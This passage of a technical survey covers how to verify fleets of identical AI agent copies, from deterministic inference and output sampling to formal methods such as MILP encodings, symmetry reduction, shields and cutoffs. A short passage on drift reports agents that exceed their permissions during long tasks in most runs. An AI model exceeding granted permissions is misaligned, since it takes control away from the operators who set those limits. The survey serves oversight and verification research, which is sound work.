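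Removing these differences means fixing the order of additions regardless of batch size. With Thinking Machines Lab's version, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. A separate test of 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with an improved component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported reducing the overhead from 61.5% to 34.35%. The slowdown can be larger when only some requests need deterministic answers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed one, throughput for all eleven fell by 56%.

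Gond and colleagues instead generate text at full speed, replay it in fixed-size blocks, and go back to the last matching token if the two disagree. Xin and colleagues keep the fast GPU programs and hold constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard one, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. With such a small slowdown, an operator has little reason to leave batch effects in a fleet that needs verification. The guarantee still holds only for a fixed hardware and software setup, so copies on two types of GPU may still differ.

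### Recomputing a sample of outputs

If the computation is deterministic, a verifier can rerun a request on a trusted machine and check for an exact match. Otherwise, the verifier has to decide whether a mismatch is larger than rounding could cause. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by making the random draws repeatable.

Many inference engines sample by giving every possible token a score, ℓ, adding random noise g multiplied by the temperature T, and choosing the token with the highest total, ℓ + Tg. The noise comes from a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the noise, recompute the scores and find the token v that the copy should have chosen. If the copy actually chose c, the discrepancy is

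δ = (ℓᵥ + Tgᵥ) − (ℓ_c + Tg_c).

δ is zero when the tokens match, small when rounding has changed the outcome of a near tie, and large when something is wrong. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range found on machines known to be running the model correctly. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished weights cut to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's short-term cache, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

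A second version compares compressed records of the network's internal activity and can detect the 4-bit weights from only two tokens. It does not check the sampling step, so a copy could pass with text it did not properly sample.

Both versions become less sensitive as the range of acceptable hardware widens. For one Qwen model, after Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different GPU setups, the standard score could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. So a fleet on uniform hardware is easier to verify. Its operator also has the weights and seeds that the token method requires. Each copy can have its own seed, as long as the operator records it.

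Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly would remove the need to rerun it, but producing them is far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

Checking a random sample of copies saves work but can miss a few bad ones. If b of n copies are wrong and the verifier checks s of them, the chance of missing every bad copy is

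C(n − b, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s copies from n. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses this formula for checking parts of a single computation. With ten bad copies among 1,000, a check of 100 misses all ten about 35% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes 258 checks. If only one copy is bad, it takes 951. Sampling suits faults that affect much of the fleet, while a single compromised copy calls for attestation of every machine.

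### Testing outputs alone

A customer or regulator may have no access to the weights, seeds or hardware. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats verification in this case as a two-sample problem, testing whether N answers from a reference model and N from the system under test could have come from the same distribution.

Their best test measures the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, with k = 0 if the answers are to different prompts. The statistic is

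average k within the first sample + average k within the second − 2 × average k between the samples.

Suppose the answer to a prompt is a single token, A or B. The reference chooses A half the time and the tested copy chooses it 70% of the time. With many samples, the share of answer pairs that match approaches 0.5 within the reference, 0.58 within the tested copy, and 0.5 between the two. The statistic adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, so it approaches 0.08. For identical distributions it approaches zero. To judge whether a result is too large to be chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates the statistic.

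The test detected quantization and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights.

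Two copies can pass the test and still differ. The test compares one position at a time, so a copy that answers AA or BB with equal probability looks identical to one that answers AB or BA with equal probability. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) measured the test's errors on known substitutions and found 4.67% false alarms and 18.67% misses. LLMmap, a method that identifies models by their characteristic answers, had 3% false alarms and 5% misses.

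Intermittent substitution is harder to catch than full substitution. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), the better versions of a conversation-based test caught 89–95% of full substitutions after four turns. When another model replaced only a quarter of the later turns at random, the detection rate after eight turns fell to about 35%. Even at its worst, Anthropic's routing error affected less than a quarter of traffic.

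False alarms also add up across a fleet. Testing 1,000 identical copies at the 5% level flags about 50 of them. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the tester can lower the threshold for each copy to 0.005%. This requires about 20,000 shuffles per copy, and more answers to keep the same power.

Testing copies one at a time cannot reveal that they share a random seed, because each copy's answers have the right distribution on their own. The cloned copies on the radio channel, which all sent or all stayed silent, would each pass this test. The tester has to give several copies the same prompt at once and check whether their answers match more often than answers from separate runs of one copy.

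### Drift after launch

Copies that match at launch may behave differently as they gain experience. They can still run the same policy with different memories. The exchangeability result allows for different memories because, before launch, each copy is equally likely to end up with any given history. But three months later, the operator might see that copy 17 has served only customers who always wanted the cheapest option. Its risk may now differ from the others', and a test of copy 1 with an empty memory is poor evidence about copy 17.

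In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in eight models. They gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, then set tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The agents chose worse tool settings in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

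It is unclear how quickly such drift builds up in real use. In the simulations of *Agent Drift* (2026), it became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites another simulation in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000. Neither figure is a sound basis for scheduling re-tests. An operator can instead measure a memory's effect directly, as *DriftGuard* (2026) does, by neutralising the memory and comparing the agent's next action and the eventual outcome with and without it.

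Some of what researchers call drift does not make the copies differ from one another. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions during long tasks. On tasks where agents did this at least once, they did it in about 83–86% of runs. Copies that share this tendency remain the same type and are likely to fail on the same tasks.

The operator can treat context that builds up during a long session like memory. The operator can reset every copy to a common state, prove the safety property for all possible memory contents, or run each copy through a fixed set of situations with its memory in place. If the copies then fall into groups that behave differently, the verifier should treat each group as a separate type.

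Fine-tuning needs no such test because changing the weights creates a new type. If each customer's copy is fine-tuned separately, a fleet of 1,000 has 1,000 types, and symmetry no longer reduces the verification work. An outsider can often detect the change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities a service reported for one output token.

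A gradual rollout limits the damage from a bad update by deliberately splitting the fleet, which contains two types of agent until the rollout finishes. InfoQ (2026) reported that after the Claude Code problems, Anthropic planned more gradual rollouts and planned to have more staff use the exact public version. Its tests had missed the faults partly because staff were running different builds.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies receive a new version. Earlier, a failure probability of one in a million per copy limited the chance of any failure to one in a thousand. If the verifier can so far only show that the new version's failure probability is at most one in 10,000, the limit becomes 900/1,000,000 + 100/10,000, or 1.09%, nearly all of it from the new copies. Both failure rates also have to hold in the mixed fleet, because the old copies now interact with new ones. A later section examines when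 such a mixture is stable.

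## Proving safety for a fixed number of copies

Once an operator has confirmed that every copy runs the same policy, a verifier can try to prove that the copies are safe together. This is simplest when the fleet size is known, as with the 40 robots in one warehouse. The verifier describes the whole fleet as one mathematical system and searches for a run in which the bad event happens. The description has four parts:

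- the environment, meaning the possible starting states, what each copy observes in each state, and which states can follow each joint action;
- the policy network, rewritten as equations and inequalities;
- a horizon, which is the number of steps to examine;
- the bad event, such as two robots coming within a metre of each other.

A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all these conditions at once. If it finds some, they describe a specific run that goes wrong. If it proves there are none, the fleet is safe for that many steps, at least in the model.

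Most of the methods in this section ignore probabilities, because the environment model lists what can happen next but not how likely it is. They suit claims that something never happens, but not the 5% collision limit on the shared radio channel. A collision is always possible there, so the solver would find one even if the limit were met.

### Turning a network into constraints

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs x = max(0, z). Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, encode this with a switch δ that must be either 0 or 1. If z always lies between l and u, the constraints are

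x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces x = z and z ≥ 0, while δ = 0 forces x = 0 and z ≤ 0. The rest of such a network is linear, so the whole network can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Suppose a robot's policy is a single ReLU. The robot measures the gap in metres to a stopped robot ahead and subtracts 2 to get z. It then moves forward by x = max(0, z), so it stays put if z is negative. The true gap d starts between 2 and 6, and the sensor error e is at most 0.5 in either direction, so z = d + e − 2 lies between −0.5 and 4.5. The gap after the move is d − x.

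To prove that this new gap is always more than 1 metre, the verifier has the solver search for a case where d − x ≤ 1. With δ = 1, the new gap is d − (d + e − 2) = 2 − e, which is at least 1.5. With δ = 0, the robot does not move and the gap is still at least 2. Neither case violates the limit, so the step is safe. If the limit were 1.8 metres, the solver would return a counterexample such as d = 4 and e = 0.5, where the robot measures 4.5, moves 2.5 and ends up 1.5 metres away.

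One ReLU gives two cases, but k ReLUs give up to 2ᵏ. Sharing weights does not reduce this number, because the copies observe different things and each needs its own switches at every step. Over ten steps, ten copies of a network with 40 ReLUs need 4,000 switches in total. Verifiers make such problems manageable by first calculating limits on every z, because a ReLU whose z cannot change sign needs no switch.

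### Bounded and unbounded horizons

Akintunde and colleagues apply this encoding to one agent without memory, in an environment that can respond to the same action in several ways. In one example, the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and each time it tries to move, it may slip to the left or right of its intended direction. With three possible outcomes per step, verifying that the agent avoids the holes for ten steps means ruling out a fall in up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. The MILP that checks whether any run reaches a hole grows in proportion to the number of steps, not the number of runs. Akintunde and colleagues also describe a version that divides the runs among separate MILPs, so that several processors can search at once and report the first violation.

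The same method applies to a fleet of memoryless copies, because n networks side by side form one larger network. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by the same researchers, handles several agents directly, but its agents use networks only for perception and choose their actions with conventional code.

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system eventually reaches a given kind of state. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by building a system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The system's state stores the machine's internal state, the current symbol, and two decimal numbers. The digits of each number represent the tape on one side of the current symbol, starting with the nearest symbol.

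Suppose the left part is 0.21, the current symbol is 1 and the right part is 0.02. To write a 2 and move right, the system puts the 2 at the front of the left part, making it 0.221, and removes the first digit of the right part. That digit, 0, becomes the current symbol, and the right part becomes 0.2. A ReLU network can do the arithmetic these steps need. The system reaches its target state exactly when the Turing machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine halts.

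Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but they have far too many states to check one by one. Even so, particular systems can have simple proofs. If the gap in front of the one-ReLU robot is between 1.5 and 6 metres, the two-case calculation shows that the gap will still be in that range after the next step, so it stays there forever. A set that contains all the starting states and the system cannot leave is called an inductive invariant, and finding one is the main way to prove safety over an unlimited number of steps.

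### Policies with memory

A copy that observes only part of the situation often needs to remember what it observed earlier. A recurrent network does this with a list of numbers y, which it updates at every step:

yₜ = ReLU(Wₓxₜ + Wₕyₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the new input and Wₓ, Wₕ and b are fixed by training. Earlier verifiers unrolled such a network into a memoryless one that took the whole history as input, and the result grew rapidly with the horizon. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, instead add constraints one step at a time, each linked to the memory from the step before.

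They also give a method for proving that such an agent stays safe forever. It calculates a set of actions that includes everything the agent could do, given any memory it could have built up while the environment stayed within a set C of safe states. If none of these actions can take the environment out of C, the agent is safe. If one of them can, the result is inconclusive, because the agent may never take that action in a state where it is dangerous.

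*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) compared these methods on a simulated lunar lander whose policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. Checking one limit on the lander's tilt after five steps took 8,649 seconds with unrolling and 78 seconds with the step-by-step encoding. At ten steps, unrolling exceeded the 10,000-second time limit, while the step-by-step encoding took 1,392 seconds. Calculating bounds beforehand reduced this to 396 seconds.

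Bounds are quick to calculate but can be much too loose. In one of their examples, a network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step. It computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), then replaces its memory z, which starts at 0, with ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z). Because y₁ is never larger than y₂, z always stays at 0. But the separate bounds only show that y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, which would allow z to grow by up to 1 at every step. They leave out the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, which the MILP includes. Similarly, if ten robots move in formation, separate bounds on each robot's position don't capture that they move together.

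The results for unlimited horizons were mixed. Hosseini and colleagues proved within 12 seconds that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. For a policy with a single layer of 32 units, one of four checks took over two hours and two timed out.

Their framework allows several agents with separate observations and memories, so it closely matches the formal model of a fleet, except that it leaves out probabilities. Partial observation makes the proof only slightly harder, because each copy's observations are just another set of constraints and the verifier can use the full state even though the copies cannot. The largest multi-agent test had only four agents, with two recurrent layers of eight units each, and covered at most nine steps. Running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The agents in this test also observed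 one another's positions, so it did not show how the method performs when they lack that information.

### Checking copies two at a time

A collision can happen between just two robots, so a verifier may be able to check pairs instead of the whole fleet. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) does this for memoryless networks by working backwards from a collision.

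Working forwards often produces false alarms. A robot that avoids another may pass it on the left or the right. Many tools use a single convex shape, which has no holes or dents, to cover everywhere the robot could end up. A convex shape that contains both routes also contains the space between them, where the other robot is, so the tool reports a possible collision.

Dong and colleagues' method, ReBAR, starts with the collision set C, which contains the relative positions of two agents that count as a collision. It then looks for the relative positions from which the agents' policies would lead to a collision one step later:

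P = {relative positions now from which the next relative position is in C}.

Calculating P exactly would take too long, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each side of the polygon, it solves one MILP that encodes both agents' networks to find how far P extends in that direction. If the whole polygon lies inside C, only agents that are already colliding can be in a collision at the next step. Agents that start apart then never collide, however many steps they take.

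The MILP models sensing error in the networks' inputs by letting each measured coordinate take any value within ε of the true one. A larger ε makes the polygon larger, and so less likely to fit inside C.

Dong and colleagues tested ReBAR on two agents trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a standard rule for avoiding collisions. The networks reproduced the rule closely, but ReBAR did not prove them safe. It found a polygonal danger zone to one side of the first agent, which contained all the collisions from two million simulated samples and some unsafe positions that the sampling had missed. Calculating the zone took about 11 seconds. During operation, the agents can check in 1.4 milliseconds whether their current positions, allowing for sensing error, might lie inside it. If not, they will not collide at the next step.

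A fleet of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With ten agents and networks of two 20-unit layers, the 45 pairs took an average of 322 seconds each to check, so the full check would take about four hours on one machine, or a little over five minutes with all pairs in parallel. The agents in this test had not learned to avoid one another, so it measured only the method's speed. A hundred agents have 4,950 pairs, which at 300 seconds each would take 17 days on one machine. If the copies are interchangeable, however, all pairs are alike and one check is enough, provided it covers every goal the two copies might have.

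Checking two robots in isolation can miss the influence of a third. Robot A might swerve to avoid robot C and hit robot B, which could not happen in a test with only A and B. Dong and colleagues therefore give each network the positions of all the agents, and when they check a pair, they allow the remaining agents to be anywhere. This can produce false alarms from arrangements that never occur in practice. The method also requires every agent to observe all the others, and Dong and colleagues leave policies with only local observations to future work.

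Other failures cannot be detected by checking agents in pairs. For example, four cars at a junction can each wait indefinitely for the next one without any two coming too close. ReBAR also checks positions only at whole steps, so the steps must be short enough that two robots cannot pass through each other between checks.

### Counting copies instead of tracking each one

When each copy has only a few possible local states, the verifier can explore all the fleet's joint states one by one. But the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) point out in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*. Ten copies with five local states each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint states.

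If the copies are interchangeable, only the number of copies in each local state matters. "Four idle, three loading and three moving" is then a single configuration, whichever robots are in each state. With n copies and m local states, there are C(n + m − 1, m − 1) configurations, because each corresponds to one arrangement of n stars (the copies) and m − 1 bars (the divisions between states) in a row. For ten copies and five states, this is C(14, 4) = 1,001.

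The technique is called symmetry reduction, and Ip and Dill's scalarsets make it safe to use. Whenever the checker reaches a joint state, it puts the copies in a standard order, for example by sorting their local states, and moves on if it has already explored that arrangement. The method also works with probabilities. If four copies are idle and each independently starts work with probability q, the number that start follows a binomial distribution, and the checker does not need to track which ones. In the earlier example of ten copies with ten memory states each, in a world of five states, symmetry reduction cuts the maximum number of joint states from 50 billion to 5 × C(19, 9) = 461,890.

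The property must also treat the copies alike. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the example of robots on a track, where a robot that has halted should know that every other robot is in the goal region. With ten robots, the property covers 90 ordered pairs, but by symmetry the verifier needs to check only one. It tracks robots 1 and 2 individually and counts how many of the other eight are in each local state. With five local states per robot, there are 25 × 495 = 12,375 configurations.

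For n copies, symmetry reduction reduces the number of states by at most a factor of n!, which is about 3.6 million for ten copies. This is enough when each copy has few local states. For example, a hundred copies with five states each have 4.6 million configurations instead of about 10⁷⁰ joint states. But if each copy has 1,000 possible memory states, even ten copies have about 3 × 10²³ configurations, and a recurrent network can have far more memory states than that. Before counting how many copies of such a network are in each state, a verifier must group the memory states into a few categories and prove that the grouping does not hide any violations.

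### Proving a filter instead of the policy

A verifier can also leave the policy unverified and put a small component, called a shield or safety filter, between the policy and the machine. The filter lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. Only the filter needs a proof, so the policy can be of any size.

For a fleet with finitely many states, an engineer can build a shield by finding every state from which the copies can still avoid the bad event, whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of this set.

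For robots, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. This lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For a robot approaching a stopped one, h could be the gap minus 1 metre. Driving forward at speed v reduces h at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(gap − 1). With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when the gap is 5 metres, and must stop when it is 1 metre. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the filter subtracts another 0.5 from the measured gap. When the policy asks for too high a speed, the filter substitutes the highest one allowed.

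This is harder in a fleet because every neighbour adds a condition, and a robot with limited acceleration may have no action that meets all of them. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) replaces the separate pairwise conditions with a single function h, which every agent applies to its own state and the states of its neighbours within a sensing radius R. A neighbour's influence on h fades smoothly to zero at distance R, so h does not jump when neighbours enter or leave range. Zhang and colleagues prove that if h satisfies the barrier condition for all agents, and there are no collisions in states where every agent's h is at least zero, then a fleet that starts in such a state stays safe. The result holds for any number of agents, and the next section covers proofs of this kind.

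In practice, Zhang and colleagues train h and the policy together as graph networks, in simulations with eight agents. The safety rate, which measures how well agents avoid collisions, stayed above 80% in tests with more than 1,000 agents. In tests with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, over 98% of agents succeeded, although agents got stuck more often as crowding increased. They also had six real drones swap places 32 times without a collision. If those trials were independent, the collision rate per trial is below about 9%, with 95% confidence.

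None of these results is a proof, because the theorem requires h to satisfy the condition in every state and training checks it only in sampled states. Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of the trained networks "difficult, if not impossible", so a learned filter brings back the problem that filters are meant to avoid. An engineer can prove a simple handwritten rule correct, such as the one for the gap, but such rules are hard to find for complicated machines.

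With limited sensing, the guarantee holds only if the sensing range is long enough for an agent to react to whatever comes into view. Two robots that drive towards each other at 2 metres per second each, and brake at 1 metre per second squared, need 4 metres between them to stop, so no filter can guarantee safety at that speed with a range of 3 metres.

An agent's guarantee also depends on its neighbours' actions, which depend on other agents that it may be unable to observe. Zhang and colleagues rely on all agents following the policy from training. Identical copies help because each one's policy accounts for how the others will behave, but a single faulty copy can then invalidate the guarantee for the copies around it.

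Local filters don't work on the shared radio channel because each copy observes only part of the situation. No copy can tell whether another is about to send, so if all copies have the same filter and nothing distinguishes them, the only way to rule out collisions is to block every message. Giving each copy its own time slot would solve this, but the slot is an identifier and so reduces the fleet's symmetry.

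### How large a network verifiers can handle

The policies in these proofs are tiny, with roughly 3,400 parameters for the lunar lander's. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check only a single pass, for example to show that small changes to an image do not change its label. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit at roughly ten million parameters. Beyond that, verification tools run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful. According to the survey, public test suites rarely include models with more than 100 million parameters, which makes progress at larger sizes hard to track.

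Researchers are still improving these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of their speed and scale. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques for dividing large models among many GPUs. This can overcome a shortage of memory, but every ReLU whose z can take either sign may still double the number of cases.

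The largest language models have around a trillion parameters, 100,000 times that ten-million limit. Their inputs are also an obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if prompts are restricted only by length, the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with that length. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts. A proof is realistic only for a more structured set of inputs, such as those that follow a fixed grammar.

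Even a valid proof would not cover errors that a compiler introduces, like the one that caused Anthropic's 2025 bug. For a fleet of language-model agents, a verifier can prove properties of the software around the models, such as a filter that restricts which files a copy may change. Claims about the models' own behaviour have to be based on statistical testing.

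## Proving safety for any number of copies

Checking a fleet of two copies, then three, then four cannot prove that fleets of every size are safe. Suppose that warehouse robots finish their shift by driving to a depot with 100 parking places. Every fleet of up to 100 robots is safe, but in a fleet of 101, one robot has nowhere to park and blocks the road. A verifier who checked every size up to 100 and then stopped would wrongly conclude that all fleets are safe. The limit is easy to find here because the depot's description includes the number of parking places, but in other systems nothing in the description reveals it.

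### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is undecidable, even though each fleet is finite and a computer could in principle check it. The undecidability result in the last section relied on numbers with unlimited digits. Here each copy can have just a few states, because the unlimited memory comes from the unlimited number of copies.

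Proofs that no algorithm can decide in general whether a fleet is safe for any number of copies usually show that the fleet can simulate a two-counter machine. This is a program that stores two whole numbers and can add 1 to either number, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a number is zero. Two-counter machines can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one of them ever stops.

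A fleet can run such a program if the environment stores the current line and every copy has two switches, A and B. The first number is the number of copies whose switch A is on, and the second is the number whose switch B is on. The environment adds 1 to the first number by having one copy turn its switch A on, and tests whether that number is zero by checking whether any copy has switch A on. The fleet stalls if the program needs to add 1 when every switch A is already on.

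Suppose the bad event is that the program stops. Each number grows by at most 1 per step, so n copies are enough to run the first n steps. If the program stops after a million steps, a fleet of a million copies will reach the bad event, although smaller fleets may stall before then. If the program never stops, every fleet is safe. An algorithm that could verify every fleet size would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. For the same reason, no general formula can give the number of fleet sizes a verifier must check.

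Verifiers can get round this by limiting how the copies interact, or by using a procedure that sometimes gives no answer.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a fleet size c such that the property holds for c copies exactly when it holds for every larger fleet. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) describe a class of systems in which the smallest cutoff is the number of copies referred to in the property. In these systems, either one copy acts alone or all copies take the same action at each step, and a copy's next state depends only on its own state and action.

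Their example is a fleet of robots that each move along a separate track and should stop between positions 2 and 4. Each robot's position sensor can be off by 1 in either direction, and the robot stops when the reading is 3 or more. At position 1 the reading is at most 2, so the robot does not stop too early. At position 4 the reading is at least 3, so it stops in time.

The property "a robot that enters the goal region never leaves it" refers to one robot, so checking a single robot is enough to verify it for every fleet. The property from the last section, that a halted robot knows that all the others are in the goal region, refers to two robots, so the verifier needs to check a fleet of two. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's tool proved this property in under 0.1 seconds, whereas a direct check of 90 robots had not finished building its model after an hour. Cutoffs can also reveal failures. For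 example, the property that a halted robot knows that the others have halted too fails with two robots, because their sensors may give different readings, and it therefore fails with any larger number.

The proof compares the runs of a small fleet with those of a large one. If we delete every copy that the property doesn't mention from a run of the large fleet, the rest is a valid run of the small fleet, because no copy relied on the deleted ones. Conversely, we can turn a run of the small fleet into a run of the large one by adding copies that imitate copy 1, each repeating copy 1's individual actions immediately afterwards. These imitators are ready for a joint action whenever copy 1 is, so they never block the others. The copies that the property mentions can therefore do the same things in both fleets.

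The imitators' actions take extra steps, so the property cannot refer to exact numbers of steps. "No robot ever halts in the restricted region" is allowed. Kouvaros and Lomuscio exclude statements about the next step because such statements could be used to count the copies, which would make the problem undecidable again.

Imitation also limits how well these copies can coordinate. If one copy can enter a tunnel, another can imitate it and follow it in, so no fleet in this class can guarantee that only one copy is inside.

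*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) summarises a later framework by Kouvaros and Lomuscio that covers several kinds of interaction. The problem is decidable if the environment only ever interacts with all copies, or with all copies of a type. If it can interact with a single copy, a cutoff may not exist. In the parking depot, for example, the environment can count the robots as they arrive one by one and respond differently to the 101st. The procedure uses an additional test to look for a cutoff, and stops without an answer if the test fails.

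### Counter abstraction

The last section's symmetry reduction counted the copies in each local state, but those counts have no upper limit when n can be any number. Counter abstraction replaces most of the fleet with a summary that, in the form used here, records only whether each local state is occupied. With five local states, there are only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets of occupied states, however large the fleet is.

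Suppose that a fleet of agents shares a plan. Each agent reads the plan and then waits. Once all of them are waiting, they start updating it together, and each agent is done when it has made its changes. Once all are done, they start reading again. An agent must never update the plan while another is reading it. The possible sets of occupied states are:

- {reading}
- {reading, waiting}
- {waiting}
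- {updating}
- {updating, done}
- {done}, after which the cycle begins again.

None of these sets contains both "reading" and "updating", so the property holds for every number of agents. The method works because the agents' rule depends only on whether all of them are waiting, which the set of occupied states shows. The set does not show whether more than half of them are waiting.

The summary also allows some behaviour that no real fleet could produce. In the set {reading, waiting}, for example, agents can keep finishing their reading forever without the "reading" state becoming empty. That does no harm here, but in other systems such impossible runs can cause false alarms.

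Ruling out false alarms requires restrictions on how the copies interact. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (2016), studied systems in which all copies act at every step. A copy's next state depends on its own state, its own action and the set of actions the others took, but not on how many copies took each action. A copy can therefore detect that it alone took a particular action. They prove that this ability makes the problem undecidable, because one copy can send a message while all the others listen. Their proof concerns liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens, so it does not settle whether the problem is decidable for safety properties alone.

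Two restrictions restore decidability. The mutual exclusion property divides local states into ordinary ones, which any number of copies can enter at once, and resources, which only one copy can enter at a time. A copy that enters a resource must return to a starting state at its next move.

A fleet with the starvation freedom property cannot use up its copies. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's example of a system without this property, a copy can use a resource only if another copy helps by taking a particular action. The helper then gets stuck permanently in a different state and cannot help again. The size of the fleet therefore limits how many times copies can use the resource, but a summary that ignores the number of copies would wrongly allow them to use it without limit.

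With both restrictions in place, the summary satisfies a property exactly when every fleet does, as long as the property does not refer to the next step. Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrate this with trains that share a tunnel with room for only one. A controller accepts requests to enter and gives some trains priority over others. The method can check whether the controller can keep two trains from being in the tunnel together. It can also check whether one or two priority trains could keep all normal trains out, however many other trains there are.

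### Neural agents and the zero-one agent

These early methods assumed that programmers had written the copies' rules by hand. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends counter abstraction to copies that use a neural network for perception and ordinary code to choose their actions.

All copies follow one agent template and start in the same local state, which consists of a private state and a percept. At each step:

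1. Ordinary code looks up which actions the local state permits, and the copy takes one of them.
2. The copy's private state changes according to its local state, its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that all the copies took.
3. The environment changes according to its own state and action and the same set.
4. The neural network receives the new private state, the old percept and the environment's state, and produces a new percept.

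Because the network receives its previous percept, it can carry some memory from one step to the next.

The verifier then builds an abstract system that tracks each of the m copies mentioned in the property individually and replaces all the others with a single "zero-one agent". This agent's state is the set of local states that at least one of the other copies occupies. Its action is a set of pairs, each consisting of an occupied state and an action that some copy takes there. Copies in the same state can take different actions if the code permits more than one, so one occupied state can lead to several at the next step.

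To show that this replacement is valid, Kouvaros and colleagues use simulation. System X simulates system Y for b steps if X can match everything that Y does for that long, as far as the property can tell. They prove three results:

- The abstract system simulates every fleet of at least m + 1 copies.
- For any number of steps b, there is a fleet large enough to simulate the abstract system for b steps.
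- Every fleet simulates every smaller fleet.

The first result holds because a copy's next state depends on the set of actions, and the zero-one agent keeps enough information to reproduce that set. The second holds because in b steps the zero-one agent can split into only finitely many groups, so a large enough fleet has a copy for each. The third holds because adding a copy that does the same as an existing one at every step leaves the set of actions unchanged, so the original copies behave as before.

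The required checks depend on the type of property. A universal property, such as a safety property, says that something holds in every possible run. To prove one for all fleets, the verifier checks the abstract system and a fleet of exactly m copies. If the abstract system passes, the property holds for every fleet of m + 1 or more copies. If the abstract system fails, some real fleet and every larger one also fail.

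An existential property says that something holds in at least one run. To check one, the verifier finds the smallest fleet size n that can simulate the abstract system for the required number of steps. The property holds for every larger fleet exactly when it holds for n copies. To prove it for all sizes, the verifier also checks each fleet size from m to n.

An emergence threshold is a fleet size at or above which a property always holds. Thresholds matter for properties that need a minimum number of copies, such as the ability to make a formation that two robots cannot. For both types of property, the method either finds a threshold or proves that none exists.

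### The guarding game

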